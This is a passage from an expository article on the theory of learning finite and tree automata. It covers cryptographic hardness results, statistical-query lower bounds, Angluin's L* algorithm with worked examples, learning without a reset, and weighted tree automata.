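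Such a generator becomes a learning problem if we treat each list of k positions as an example and the corresponding output bit as its label. The hidden rule is to look up the seed at those positions and apply P. If an efficient learner could learn this rule, we could train it on some of the output bits and test it on the rest. If it predicted the test bits better than chance, they must have come from the generator, because no learner can predict coin tosses. The learner would therefore let us tell the generator's output from coin tosses, which the assumption says no efficient algorithm can do. Daniely and Vardi encode the positions so that the examples are uniformly random strings and a small automaton can compute the labels. Under the assumption, then, no single efficient learner can do even slightly better than guessing on all such automata.

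The assumption requires only that some suitable rule P exists. One concrete candidate adds the parity of some of the k bits to the majority vote of the others. Applebaum and Lovett showed that rules of this type resist two broad classes of attack. According to Daniely and Vardi, these classes include all known attacks on such generators.

### Labels for the next symbol

Learning might also become easier if the learner gets more information about each string. In *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting*, Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025) study a learner that sees only accepted strings but is told, for every prefix, whether the prefix is itself in the language and which next symbols can still lead to an accepted string. Language models supply similar information when they generate text by choosing only among the likelier next tokens, because those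 tokens form a list of allowed continuations.

For some classes, these labels greatly reduce the number of examples needed. A learner can identify a conjunction such as "the second bit is 1 and the fourth is 0" from a single accepted string, because the labels show that 0 can't come second, 1 can't come fourth, and either symbol can appear anywhere else. With ordinary labels, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of bits.

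But for automata in general, the labels can carry almost no information. Any automaton A that accepts only strings of N bits can be turned into one for strings of N + 1 bits, which accepts a string if the final bit is 1 or A accepts the first N bits. This adds at most N + 1 states. Every prefix shorter than N bits can now continue with either symbol, since a final 1 always leads to acceptance, so the labels for these prefixes are the same for every A. After N bits, a 1 can always follow, but a 0 can follow only if A accepts those bits. The label for whether a 0 can follow is therefore the same as the ordinary label for A, and anyone who has the ordinary label can fill in all the others. An efficient learner in the new setting would also learn from ordinary examples, which Kearns and Valiant's result rules out if RSA is secure. Bhattamishra and colleagues argued in a 2023 workshop paper that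 learning from these labels was feasible, but they now retract that claim.

### Parity and statistical queries

Hardness can also depend on how an algorithm uses its data, as with parity rules. A parity rule checks whether a string of n bits has an odd number of 1s in a hidden subset of positions. An automaton can do this by tracking its position in the string and the parity so far. It needs one start state and two states for each bit, which makes 2n + 1 states, or 201 for 100 bits.

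Michael Kearns introduced statistical queries to model learners that use data only through averages. The learner specifies a property of labelled strings and a tolerance τ, and receives the probability of that property to within τ, but never sees individual examples. For instance, it could request the probability that the third bit equals the label. On uniformly random strings, if the hidden subset has at least two positions, that probability is one half whether or not the third position belongs to the subset.

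Cleverer queries do not help much. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all strings, so their labels are uncorrelated. A basic identity of Fourier analysis then implies that, for all but at most 1/τ² of the rules, a query's answer lies within the tolerance τ of the answer for random labels, so a single query can detect only a few rules. With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, each query can rule out at most a million of about 10^30 candidates, so the learner may need about 10^24 queries. Unlike the cryptographic results, this argument requires no unproved assumption.

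With individual examples, Gaussian elimination solves the same problem easily. Suppose there are three positions, and let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be 1 for the positions in the hidden subset and 0 for the others. The learner sees 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1, and 111 with label 0. Modulo 2, these examples give the equations

a₁ + a₂ = 1
a₂ + a₃ = 1
a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the last gives a₃ = 1. The second then gives a₂ = 0, and the first gives a₁ = 1, so the subset is positions 1 and 3. For 100 positions, 110 random examples determine the answer with probability above 99.9%, and a computer solves the equations in a fraction of a second. The method requires every label to be correct, and nobody knows an efficient method for noisy data.

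A class that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn may therefore still be easy for another kind of algorithm. These lower bounds still matter in practice. *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 result by Abbe and colleagues that stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, is only as powerful as statistical queries when it averages over large batches of examples or computes with low precision. Daniely and Vardi note that the statistical-query model does not cover gradient descent that processes examples one at a time.

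### Hardness from the transitions alone

Parity is hard for statistical queries because of the language that the automaton recognises. Giapitzakis and colleagues ask whether the transitions alone can cause the same difficulty. They study semiautomata, which have states and transitions but no fixed start state and no accepting states. The learner receives a random start state and a random word, and must predict the final state.

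In their construction, each letter corresponds to a swap of two states. For each semiautomaton, a coin toss decides for every letter whether it performs its swap or leaves all states unchanged. Two semiautomata with N states that read the same word from the same start state will agree on the final state about 1/N of the time by chance. Giapitzakis and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the coin tosses, the actual rate for words of length T differs from 1/N by at most

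(1 − 1/(2N))^T.

For 20 states, words of about 1,700 letters bring this difference below 1/20!, or roughly 4 × 10^(−19). The construction yields a family of N! semiautomata that are almost uncorrelated with one another, like the parity rules. A statistical-query learner can't learn this family efficiently, because it would need either more than polynomially many queries or answers more precise than any polynomial amount of data could provide.

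The result, which Giapitzakis and colleagues published at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, requires an alphabet whose size grows at least in proportion to N³ ln N. It also covers only algorithms that use statistical queries. Gaussian elimination, which is not such an algorithm, learns parity efficiently. Giapitzakis and colleagues knew of no learnability results for semiautomata, so it is unclear whether a similar method exists for them.

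### How far to trust the assumptions

The theorems that cover every efficient algorithm depend on assumptions that could turn out to be false, and one of those assumptions already has. In 2014, Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz derived the hardness of learning automata from a new assumption about random constraint problems, in which an algorithm has to recognise that a large random set of conditions is impossible to satisfy. Servedio reports that other researchers soon found an efficient algorithm for the problem, which refuted the assumption. The conclusion about automata still holds under other assumptions, including the security of RSA, the difficulty of refuting random logical formulas, and the existence of local pseudorandom generators.

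These theorems assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the underlying problem as its size grows. An attack on RSA keys of one fixed length, or on the way some software uses RSA, would therefore not affect Kearns and Valiant's argument. A polynomial-time factoring algorithm, which a large quantum computer could run, would defeat that argument. It would not defeat Daniely and Vardi's result, whose assumption doesn't involve factoring.

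Ciphers based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, provide further evidence that automata are hard to learn. Servedio describes how Klivans and Sherstov used lattice ciphers designed by Oded Regev to prove that another class is hard to learn. A small formula can perform the decryption in these ciphers, so the repeated-input construction would turn it into a small automaton. If the ciphers resist quantum attacks, automata are hard for quantum learners too. An attack that works only on lattices with special algebraic structure would not by itself undermine this argument, because Regev's ciphers don't rely on such structure.

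The conclusion has several independent supports, so it would probably still stand if any one of them failed. But it concerns only the worst case, because each proof constructs automata with a secret built into them, such as a decryption key or a random seed.

### Random automata

The simplest way to study typical automata is to choose them at random. In 1992, Kevin Lang found in experiments that random automata can be approximately learned from a sparse sample of uniformly random strings. Freund and colleagues proved in 1997 that a learner can succeed even if an adversary chooses the transitions, as long as coin tosses decide which states accept. But their learner sees a label at every step of a random walk through the automaton, which gives it much more information than one label per string.

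In July 2009, Kontorovich announced an efficient algorithm for the same kind of automata that needed only one label per string and worked for any distribution of strings, but withdrew the paper, *Random DFAs are Efficiently PAC Learnable*, 18 days later, after Dana Angluin and Lev Reyzin had found an error. The following year, the three of them and David Eisenstat showed that even if both the transitions and the accepting states are random, an adversary who picks the distribution of strings can usually make the automaton compute a parity rule that efficient statistical-query learners cannot learn.

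That left the case in which the automaton and the strings are both random. Fish and Reyzin (2017) reported in *Open Problem* that nobody had found an algorithm faster than brute force or any significant evidence of hardness. They proposed a route to a faster algorithm based on a conjecture about meeting times. If two copies of an automaton start in different states and read the same random letters, they will usually reach the same state at some point and remain in the same state as each other from then on. They conjectured that this happens quickly enough for the last few letters of a string to almost always determine its label.

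*Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (Cheng, November 2026) disproved the conjecture and solved the learning problem in a different way. In a random automaton with n states and two letters, the proportion of words of length cn that take two given states to different states tends to e^(−c) as n grows. This is about 37% for words of length n and about 14% for words of length 2n.

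Cheng's learner receives uniformly random words of a fixed length, each with a single label, and must predict the labels of new words of the same length. For any fixed β, Cheng gives a polynomial-time algorithm that succeeds on all but a fraction of transition tables, and this fraction shrinks faster than n^(−β). On the tables where it succeeds, the algorithm works for every start state and every choice of accepting states.

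The main obstacle is that each word has only one ending, so the learner never sees how the same hidden state responds to two different continuations. Cheng uses averages to overcome this. For a given stretch of letters, called the history, the algorithm estimates the average label of words that end with the history followed by one continuation. It does the same for a second continuation and multiplies the two averages. The product describes two independent copies of the automaton that read the same history and then different continuations. In some cases the two copies are in the same state by the end of the history, but in others they are still in different states, and the algorithm must remove the contribution of those cases.

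To remove it, the algorithm compares histories of two consecutive lengths. Let J be the product averaged over all histories of one length, and J′ the same quantity for histories one letter longer. Let x be the proportion of separate pairs that stay separate for one more letter, which is about 1 − 1/n. The contribution of the separate pairs shrinks by almost exactly the factor x, so it nearly cancels in

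(J′ − xJ) / (1 − x).

This leaves the average product for two continuations from the same state, which no single word could show. From many such products, the algorithm reconstructs the states the automaton keeps returning to, with their transitions and labels. It then runs the reconstructed automaton on a new word to predict its label.

Together with Daniely and Vardi's theorem, this means that some automata are hard to learn from uniformly random strings, if their assumption holds, but that such automata are rare among random two-letter automata. However, an automaton that describes a useful process has structure that a random table almost never has, so we can infer little from Cheng's theorem about the automata that a designer or scientist would care about.

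The algorithm is also far from practical. In a basic version for words of length n, the bound on the first batch of data grows like n^573,722. Trying every possible automaton would take fewer steps when the target has fewer than roughly 280,000 states. The true requirements may be much lower. Cheng tested the reconstruction step in simulations on 61 automata with 6 to 16 states, using exact averages instead of estimates. Histories of only 20 letters were enough to recover 58 of them. The other three had pairs of states that no word brings to the same state. Cheng leaves open whether a proof can bring the bound closer to these results, and whether the method extends to alphabets with more than two letters.

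## Learning finite automata by asking questions

The hardness results for random examples concern learners that cannot choose their data. In 1987, Dana Angluin showed, without any unproved assumption, that a learner can identify any finite automaton exactly in polynomial time if it can also choose strings and ask about them. Her algorithm, L*, uses two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks a teacher whether a string of its choice belongs to the unknown language. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a counterexample, which is a string that the proposed automaton classifies wrongly.

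### What a state is

L* relies on a definition of a DFA's states that uses only which strings are in the language. Two prefixes x and y are equivalent if, for every continuation z, the strings xz and yz are either both in the language or both outside it. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, this relation sorts the prefixes of a regular language into finitely many classes, and the language's smallest DFA has exactly one state for each class. *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* (Fisman, 2018) treats this theorem as the foundation of L* and its successors.

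In the language of binary strings whose number of 1s is divisible by three, the prefixes 1 and 01111 are equivalent, because both need two more 1s, or five, or eight, and so on, to reach a multiple of three. The prefixes 1 and 11 are not, because adding a 1 to each gives 11, which is outside the language, and 111, which is inside. Prefixes fall into three classes, one for each remainder when the number of 1s is divided by three, so the smallest automaton has three states.

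A learner can therefore find the states by trying the same continuations after different prefixes. A random sample of long strings rarely allows such a comparison, so Cheng's algorithm for random automata had to reconstruct the comparison from averages. With membership queries, a learner can compare two prefixes on the same continuation by asking two questions.

Membership queries also remove the difficulty behind the first NP-hardness results. A learner's data can be arranged in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each continuation, where each entry records whether the combined string is in the language. A fixed sample leaves many entries blank. *Inferring Automata and its Application to Compositional Verification* (Easwaran, 2005) presents Gold's proof as showing that it is NP-complete to decide whether the blanks can be filled in so that the table describes an automaton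 with no more states than there are prefixes already chosen. A learner with membership queries doesn't have to guess the missing entries, because it can ask whether each string is in the language.

### The L* algorithm

L* starts with a small version of this table and enlarges it when necessary. It keeps a set S of prefixes, which stand for the states found so far, and a set E of continuations. Both sets initially contain only the empty string. The table has a row for each prefix in S and for each of these prefixes extended by one letter. L* fills in the entries using membership queries.

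Before L* can propose an automaton, the table must be closed and consistent. It is closed if every extended prefix has the same row as some prefix in S. If an extended prefix has a new row, it leads to a state that S doesn't yet represent, so L* adds that prefix to S. The table is consistent if any two prefixes in S with the same row still have matching rows after any letter is appended to both. If appending some letter a gives them different rows, those rows differ for some continuation e in E. The continuation ae therefore separates the original two prefixes, and L* adds it to E.

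L* then reads an automaton off the table. Its states are the different rows of S, and it starts in the row of the empty string. From the row of a prefix s, the letter a leads to the row of sa. Closedness ensures that this next state exists, and consistency ensures that there is only one. A state accepts if the prefixes in S that share its row are in the language. Easwaran gives Angluin's proof that no smaller automaton fits the table. L* proposes this automaton in an equivalence query. If it receives a counterexample, it adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to S.

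In the divisible-by-three example, the empty string and 0 are in the language, but 1 is not. The row of 1 is new, so L* adds 1 to S and asks about 10 and 11. Neither is in the language, so both have the same row as 1, and the table is closed. The first hypothesis has two states and accepts only strings without a 1. It starts in an accepting state, stays there while it reads 0s, and moves at the first 1 to a rejecting state that it never leaves.

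Suppose the teacher returns the counterexample 111. L* adds 11 and 111 to S. The prefixes 1 and 11 still have the same row, but after another 1 they become 11 and 111, and only 111 is in the language. The table is inconsistent, so L* adds the continuation 1 as a second column:

| Prefix | Prefix alone | Prefix followed by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| empty string | yes | no |
| 1 | no | no |
| 11 | no | yes |
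| 111 | yes | no |

The empty string and 111 have the same row, which leaves three different rows. The extended prefixes add no new rows. In the new hypothesis, each 1 leads to the next state and the third returns to the start, so the teacher confirms it.

### How many questions L* needs

Every counterexample leads to at least one new row, and the number of different rows can't exceed n, the number of states in the smallest correct automaton. L* therefore makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals. If the alphabet has k letters and the longest counterexample has m symbols, Easwaran's bound on the number of membership queries is

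(k + 1) · (n + m(n − 1)) · n.

For 100 states, two letters and counterexamples of up to 1,000 symbols, this is about 30 million queries. Almost all of them come from adding every prefix of every counterexample to the table.

*Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (Rivest and Schapire, 1989) introduced methods for learning without restarting the machine. Their work also produced a more efficient way to use a counterexample. The learner replaces the first i symbols of the counterexample with the prefix in S that stands for the state its hypothesis reaches after those symbols, and asks about the resulting string. For i = 0, the string is the counterexample itself, so the answer is the true label. When the learner has replaced every symbol, the answer is the label the hypothesis gave. These two answers differ, so the answer changes somewhere in between, and a binary search finds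 such a point with about log₂ m questions. The part of the counterexample after that point separates two prefixes that the hypothesis treated as the same state, and the learner needs to add only that part to E.

With the counterexample 111, the strings for i = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 111, 111, 11 and 1, and the answers are yes, yes, no and no. The answer changes when the learner replaces the second symbol, which leaves 1, the same continuation that L* added before.

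With this change, the table for 100 states has at most 300 rows and 100 columns, and the binary searches add about a thousand queries. The total falls from 30 million queries to about 31,000. Later versions replace the table with a decision tree that stores only the continuations needed to tell states apart. Fisman reports that one of them, TTT, outperforms the other variants in practice, although its worst-case bound is no better than that of earlier tree-based versions. Researchers have also adapted L* to handle trees and nondeterministic automata, and to extract automata from neural networks.

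### Why both kinds of question matter

A learner that can only make membership queries may need exponentially many to find a password. An automaton that accepts a single n-bit string needs n + 2 states: one for each number of correct bits read so far, from 0 to n, and one for strings that can no longer match. Each "no" answer rules out only one possible password, so the learner may need 2^n − 1 queries even if it knows that exactly one n-bit string is correct. For a 40-bit password, the automaton has 42 states, but finding it can take about a trillion queries. Faster computers wouldn't reduce this number, because the learner lacks data rather than computing time.

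One equivalence query solves this problem. The learner proposes an automaton that rejects every string, and the only possible counterexample is the password. But this depends on which hypotheses are allowed. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) shows that a learner who may propose only single passwords may again need 2^n − 1 queries, because each proposal rules out just one password.

Equivalence queries alone could give the learner enough data if it could propose any rule at all. Angluin describes how it could run a form of the halving algorithm, proposing the majority vote of the remaining candidates each time. For automata with 100 states and two letters, about 1,430 proposals would be enough, but computing the vote is infeasible, and the resulting rule may not be a small automaton.

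Angluin later proved that if every proposal must be an automaton, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all automata from equivalence queries alone. Fisman notes that this result assumes arbitrary counterexamples, and that an efficient algorithm exists if the teacher always returns the first counterexample in a fixed ordering of strings. If RSA is secure, letting the learner propose any quickly computable hypothesis wouldn't help when counterexamples are arbitrary, because random examples could replace the teacher and turn the learner into the kind of PAC learner that Kearns and Valiant ruled out.

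### Doing without a perfect teacher

Few real sources of data can confirm that a hypothesis is exactly right. Angluin's substitute is to test the hypothesis on random labelled strings, much as in the conversion of an online learner into a PAC learner. A string that the hypothesis gets wrong serves as the counterexample. The learner tests its i-th hypothesis on

(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

examples, rounded up, and stops if the hypothesis passes. A hypothesis with error above ε then passes its test with probability at most δ/2^i. Adding these probabilities over all tests gives at most δ, so the result satisfies the PAC condition.

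For an error of 5% and a confidence of 99%, the first test takes 106 examples and the hundredth takes 1,479. A 100-state automaton therefore needs at most about 79,000 random examples, plus the membership queries. That is about four times the counting bound of 19,900, but a computer can actually carry out this procedure.

Random testing will usually miss the password. If the test strings are uniformly random, a hypothesis that rejects every string is wrong on only one in 2^n and will almost certainly pass. The PAC guarantee allows this because it permits errors on sufficiently rare strings, but the hypothesis is useless to someone who needs the password.

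The learner can also use its own prediction errors as counterexamples. Blum's *Learning finite state environments* describes a learner that predicts with its current model and stops to experiment only after a mistake. Each mistake leads it to at least one new state, so the number of mistakes never exceeds the number of states. With 100 states, it makes at most 99 mistakes, far fewer than the halving algorithm's bound. The experiments provide information that predictions alone do not, and the computation is feasible.

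Engineers use similar substitutes to learn models of existing hardware and software. They answer membership queries by feeding inputs to the system and recording its outputs, and they replace equivalence queries with a set of test sequences. Fisman lists applications to bank cards, network protocols, botnets and old software. In some kinds of formal verification, a program called a model checker can answer the equivalence queries instead. Tests can miss a hidden state that only one long input reaches, just as random testing misses the password.

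### Learning without a reset

L* also assumes that every query begins in the start state. That works for software a tester can restart, but an agent can't restart the world. Blum's example is a box with buttons and lights. Pressing a button changes the box's state, and the lights depend on that state, but different states may show the same lights. Without a reset button, the learner has to work out which state the box is in while still learning what the box does.

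Rivest and Schapire solved this problem with homing sequences. A homing sequence is a fixed series of actions whose observed outputs always reveal the final state, whatever the starting state was. Suppose a box has a light that is on whenever the number of 1s pressed so far is divisible by three. Pressing 1 once is a homing sequence for this box, because someone who has lost count can compare the light before and after the press to find the new count's remainder when divided by three. If the light goes from on to off, the remainder is 1. If it stays off, the remainder is 2, and if it goes from off to on, the remainder is 0.

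Every finite automaton has a homing sequence. Someone who knows the automaton can build one by starting with the empty sequence and looking for two starting states that give the same outputs but lead to different final states. Some string of at most n − 1 symbols tells these final states apart, and appending it to the sequence removes the ambiguity. This step is needed at most n − 1 times, so the finished sequence has at most (n − 1)² symbols.

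A learner that knows a homing sequence can run it before each question. Whenever the sequence produces the same outputs, the learner ends in the same state and can treat that state as a start state. It can't choose which state it reaches, so it runs a separate copy of L* for each series of outputs it has seen. There are at most n copies, and after each run of the homing sequence the learner can ask the next question for one of them. The total number of questions is therefore at most about n times as large as with a reset. The number of actions is still polynomial in n, but it can be large. For 100 states, the learner asks about three million questions, and if the homing sequence has the maximum length of 9,801 symbols, running it before each one takes some 30 billion actions.

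If the learner doesn't know a homing sequence, it starts with a guess. If running the guess twice produces the same outputs but the box then behaves differently, the guess isn't a homing sequence, so the learner extends it and starts again. Rivest and Schapire proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this method finds a correct automaton in time polynomial in the number of states, the length of the longest counterexample and log(1/δ).

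The guarantee requires that the agent can get from any state to any other. Otherwise, it might enter a part of the environment it can't leave, and never learn about the rest. Kosoy criticises a similar restriction in the known algorithms for decision processes.

Rivest and Schapire's method still needs counterexamples, except for automata in which every letter permutes the states, as in the divisible-by-three box. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* (Ron and Rubinfeld, 1997) extends this exception to all automata with a small cover time. The cover time is the smallest number of random steps that, from any starting state, visits every state with probability at least one half. L* needs counterexamples mainly to discover states it hasn't reached, and in these automata a random walk reaches them all fairly soon. Ron and Rubinfeld's learner runs in time polynomial in the cover time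 and needs neither a teacher nor a reset. It also works when observations are wrong at random, as long as each is more likely to be right than wrong.

A password automaton has an exponential cover time, so the method fails there, as it must. The learner also needs to know an upper bound on the cover time in advance. It can't estimate one efficiently, because until it finds the password, the automaton looks exactly like one with a single state. Accepting an approximate model doesn't clearly avoid the problem. With a reset, the learner can aim for a small error on random strings from the start state, but Ron and Rubinfeld know of no natural equivalent of PAC learning for a learner that makes one continuous walk.

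### Where membership queries do not help

Kearns and Valiant's hardness proof for automata doesn't apply to learning with membership queries, because the learner can ask about strings that would never occur in the data, such as strings in which the repeated copies of the encrypted input disagree. These strings don't encode any message, but the automaton still classifies them, and the classifications help L* reconstruct the automaton.

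A single small automaton can't defend against such strings by rejecting them, because it would have to store the entire first copy to compare it with the later ones. If the copy has n bits, there are 2^n possible copies, and the right continuation is different for each, so by the Myhill–Nerode theorem the automaton would need at least 2^n states. But a list of n small automata can reject them if each one checks one bit position and a string counts as accepted only when all of them accept it. Such a list is called an intersection of automata.

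In 1991, Angluin and Kharitonov's *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* proved that intersections of automata are hard to learn even with membership queries. The proof uses ciphers that stay secure even when an attacker can have any encrypted messages decrypted before receiving the one to break. A learner trying to predict decryptions makes the same kind of request with each membership query, so an efficient learner for a class that can express the decryption rule would break the cipher. Such ciphers exist if RSA is secure or if factoring Blum integers is hard, the same assumptions Kearns and Valiant used. The result also covers Boolean formulas, nondeterministic automata and context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as balanced brackets.

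Even ordinary automata become hard to learn again if the learner may ask only about strings from a restricted set, such as those the data source can produce. This restriction is realistic in some applications. In Angluin's example, a system learning to recognise tumours would have to generate artificial X-ray images and ask an expert about them. L* often asks about strings that nobody would otherwise encounter, and its efficiency depends on getting correct answers about them.

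For some classes, Angluin and Kharitonov proved only that membership queries make no essential difference. One is the class of formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which join conjunctions with "or". The argument uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Suppose each example comes with a signature, and the rule to be learned rejects every string without a valid one. The learner can't forge signatures, so it gets informative answers only about examples it has already seen. If suitable signature schemes exist, DNF formulas of polynomial size are either not learnable even with membership queries, or learnable from random examples alone, at least when the distribution is not too complex. Lange and Qiao's *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) covers a newer setting, where the learner must also check its assumptions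 about the distribution.

Under the same cryptographic assumptions, Angluin and Kharitonov also showed that joining simple, learnable formulas with "and" can produce an unlearnable class, which matters for Kosoy's search for a compositional language. Formulas in which each variable appears at most once are efficiently learnable with membership queries, but the class formed by joining three of them with "and" is not. They left the case of two formulas open, but either answer gives a learnable class that becomes unlearnable when its members are joined in pairs. If pairs are not learnable, the single formulas are such a class. If pairs are learnable, the pairs are such a class, because joining two pairs can express any combination of three formulas.

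## Tree automata and beliefs about programs

Tree automata extend finite automata from strings to trees, such as the syntax tree of a program or the parse tree of a sentence. Angluin's L* algorithm can be adapted to learn them, although the resources it needs can grow much faster than they do for strings. Kosoy wants to use tree automata to represent what an agent believes about programs it hasn't run.

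### Running an automaton on a tree

Every symbol in these trees has a fixed number of children, called its rank. In Boolean expressions, "and" and "or" have rank 2, "not" has rank 1, and the constants "true" and "false" have rank 0, so they are leaves. A bottom-up tree automaton gives each leaf a state and then works towards the root. Its transition table lists the state a node gets for every symbol and every combination of child states. The automaton accepts a tree if the root gets an accepting state.

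A tree automaton needs only two states, T and F, to evaluate Boolean expressions. In "(false or true) and (not false)", the leaves get the states F, T and F. The "or" combines F and T into T, the "not" turns F into T, and the "and" combines T and T into T. If T is the only accepting state, the automaton accepts exactly the true expressions, however large they are.

A string can be written as a tree that never branches. Its first letter sits above a leaf that marks the start, and each later letter sits above the one before. On such trees, a tree automaton works like an ordinary one, so an efficient learner for tree automata would also learn ordinary automata efficiently. All the hardness results for learning ordinary automata from random examples therefore apply to tree automata too.

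Branching also raises the amount of data needed, because a symbol of rank r requires n^r table entries in an automaton with n states. With 100 states, one symbol of rank 2 and two kinds of leaf, the table has 10,002 entries, compared with 200 for an ordinary automaton with 100 states and two letters. At the same error and confidence as before, the counting bound rises from about 19,900 examples to about 923,000.

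### From continuations to contexts

For trees, the counterpart of a continuation is a context, a tree with exactly one hole that a subtree can fill. Two trees are equivalent if, for every context, putting either in the hole gives the same answer. "True" and "not false" are equivalent, because swapping one for the other never changes the value of a larger expression. The Myhill–Nerode theorem also holds for regular tree languages, those that tree automata can recognise, so the smallest complete automaton again has one state for each equivalence class.

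*Learning Context-Free Grammars from Structural Data in Polynomial Time* (Sakakibara, 1988) used this idea to extend L* to trees. The table's rows are now trees and its columns are contexts. *MAT Learners for Recognizable Tree Languages and Tree Series* (Drewes, 2009) illustrates the method with trees built from a leaf a, a symbol g with one child and a symbol f with two. The example language contains every tree in which no node has the same label as its parent.

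L* starts with the tree a and asks about a, g(a) and f(a, a). All three are in the language, so the first hypothesis has one state and accepts everything. Suppose the teacher returns the counterexample g(g(a)). L* adds its subtrees to the table and finds that a and g(a) have the same row, even though putting another g on top gives a tree in the language in one case and outside it in the other. It therefore adds the context "under g" as a column. A second counterexample, f(f(a, a), a), leads in the same way to the context "first child of f, next to a". The table then has four different rows:

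| Tree | On its own | Under g | First child of f, next to a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | yes | yes |
| g(a) | yes | no | yes |
| f(a, a) | yes | yes | no |
| g(g(a)) | no | no | no |

These are the four states of the correct automaton. It only needs to record the label at the top of a subtree, or that the subtree has already broken the rule.

### The cost of branching

Sakakibara's method needs at most n equivalence queries for an automaton with n states, but its table can become very large. It stores every subtree of every counterexample, and it needs a row for each tree that a single symbol can build from the stored ones. With 100 states and counterexamples of 1,000 nodes, it may store about 100,000 trees, and one symbol of rank 2 can then add 10 billion rows. Drewes gives a general running time that is polynomial in the number of transitions and in m^r, where m is the size of the largest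 counterexample and r is the highest rank.

Drewes and Johanna Högberg developed a learner that avoids most of this work. It goes through a counterexample from the leaves upwards, replaces each subtree with the stored tree that represents its state, and uses a membership query to check whether the answer changes. If the answer changes, the surrounding context separates the subtree from its replacement. This is the tree version of Rivest and Schapire's way of using counterexamples. If the hypothesis has no transition for some subtree yet, the learner adds one.

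The learner also ignores dead trees, which are trees that can't be part of any accepted tree. In the example above, g(g(a)) is dead. Ignoring dead trees can save many transitions. Drewes, Högberg and Maletti, in *MAT Learners for Tree Series*, describe an automaton with four states and 10 transitions that would need 31 transitions if it had to cover dead trees too.

The drawback is more equivalence queries, up to one for each state and each transition, plus a final one. For 100 states and 500 transitions, that is up to 601 queries instead of 100, but the table has at most 500 rows and about 100 columns. If the automaton uses every combination of states, it has at least n^r transitions, so any learner needs at least n^r steps to write them all down. Kasprzik's *One-shot learning and the polynomial characterizability barrier* therefore suggests measuring efficiency against the number of possible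 transitions, since learners of this type are polynomial in the number of states only when the rank is fixed.

The learner in Besombes and Marion's *Learning Tree Languages from Positive Examples and Membership Queries* uses no equivalence queries. It starts with accepted trees that together use every transition of the unknown automaton. Such a sample doesn't determine the language by itself. For example, the tree a(b(b), c(c(c))) is a sufficient sample both for the language in which the chain of b's has even length and the chain of c's has odd length, and for the language in which both chains can have any length. A membership query about a(b, c(c(c))) distinguishes the two languages. Kasprzik found that the published algorithm could keep selecting the same inconsistency forever, and added a check that makes it stop while keeping it polynomial in the size of the sample.

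The sample can be exponentially large. Besombes and Marion consider a language that contains just one tree, in which every branch has the same length. If the tree has 30 levels of inner nodes, each with two children, an automaton with 31 states can recognise it, but the tree has more than a billion leaves. Equivalence queries don't help, because this tree is the only possible counterexample to the hypothesis that the language is empty. Strings don't have this problem, because two small automata that disagree always disagree on some short string.

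### Learning grammars from the shapes of sentences

Sakakibara's main goal was to learn context-free grammars. Angluin and Kharitonov proved that these are hard to learn from strings, even with membership queries, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Sakakibara's learner also receives the shape of each parse tree, without the names of the grammatical categories. For "the old dog sleeps", the shape shows that "the old dog" is a unit, but not that it is a noun phrase.

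Nested brackets show why this information matters. No finite automaton can recognise the language (), (()), ((())) and so on, because the prefixes "(", "((", "(((" and so on all need different continuations and so fall into infinitely many classes. The parse trees, however, have only four classes of subtree: a left bracket, a right bracket, a complete unit, and anything that can't occur. Complete units form a single class because any one can replace any other, however deeply nested. The shapes of the parse trees of any context-free grammar form a regular tree language, so the tree version of L* can learn them.

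Without the shapes, the learner would have to work out which words belong together. A sentence of 20 words has about 1.8 billion possible shapes even if every unit has exactly two parts.

The learned grammar produces the same parse-tree shapes as the original, as well as the same strings. The running time is polynomial in the size of the largest counterexample and the number of states of the smallest tree automaton that recognizes the shapes. This automaton can be exponentially larger than the grammar, because the shapes omit category names, so a subtree may fit several categories and the automaton must track all of them.

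Besombes and Marion defend the use of tree shapes by assuming that children perceive the structure of sentences before they know the grammar. XML is a less speculative application. Its documents have explicitly nested parts, so the tree is visible, and a server that rejects invalid documents can answer membership queries. Kanazawa's *Learning Context-Free Grammars from Positive Data and Membership Queries* reviews algorithms that learn restricted classes of grammars from strings alone.

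### Trees with numerical values

A weighted tree automaton assigns each tree a number instead of a yes or no. For each possible run on the tree, it multiplies the weights of the transitions used and the final weight of the state at the root, then adds up these products over all runs. Probabilistic tree automata are a special case. To learn a weighted automaton, the learner asks for a tree's value instead of its membership, and a counterexample is a tree for which the hypothesis gives the wrong value.

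Amaury Habrard and José Oncina showed in 2006 that a learner can learn a weighted tree automaton in time polynomial in the size of the automaton and of the largest counterexample, as long as the weights come from a number system with all four arithmetic operations, such as the fractions. Their method adds a state only when a row of its table is not a linear combination of the rows that already represent states.

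Suppose the value of a tree is the number of its leaves labelled 1, and all other leaves are labelled 0. Trees with different numbers of 1s have different rows, so the table has infinitely many rows. But in any context, a tree with five 1s adds five to the total, so its row is

5 × (row of the leaf 1) − 4 × (row of the leaf 0).

Every other row is a similar combination of these two, so two states are enough. If division is possible but subtraction is not, related algorithms can learn deterministic weighted automata by assigning two trees to the same state when one tree's row is a multiple of the other's.

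Weights can make nondeterministic tree automata easier to compare. *Complexity of Equivalence and Learning for Multiplicity Tree Automata* (2014) cites a proof that a randomised algorithm can check in polynomial time whether two weighted tree automata compute the same function. The corresponding problem for unweighted nondeterministic tree automata is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. The paper also proves the first lower bounds on the number of queries needed to learn weighted tree automata exactly. All these results assume that the learner receives exact values. If the values are probabilities and the learner sees only random outcomes, it has to estimate them.

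### What an agent believes about programs

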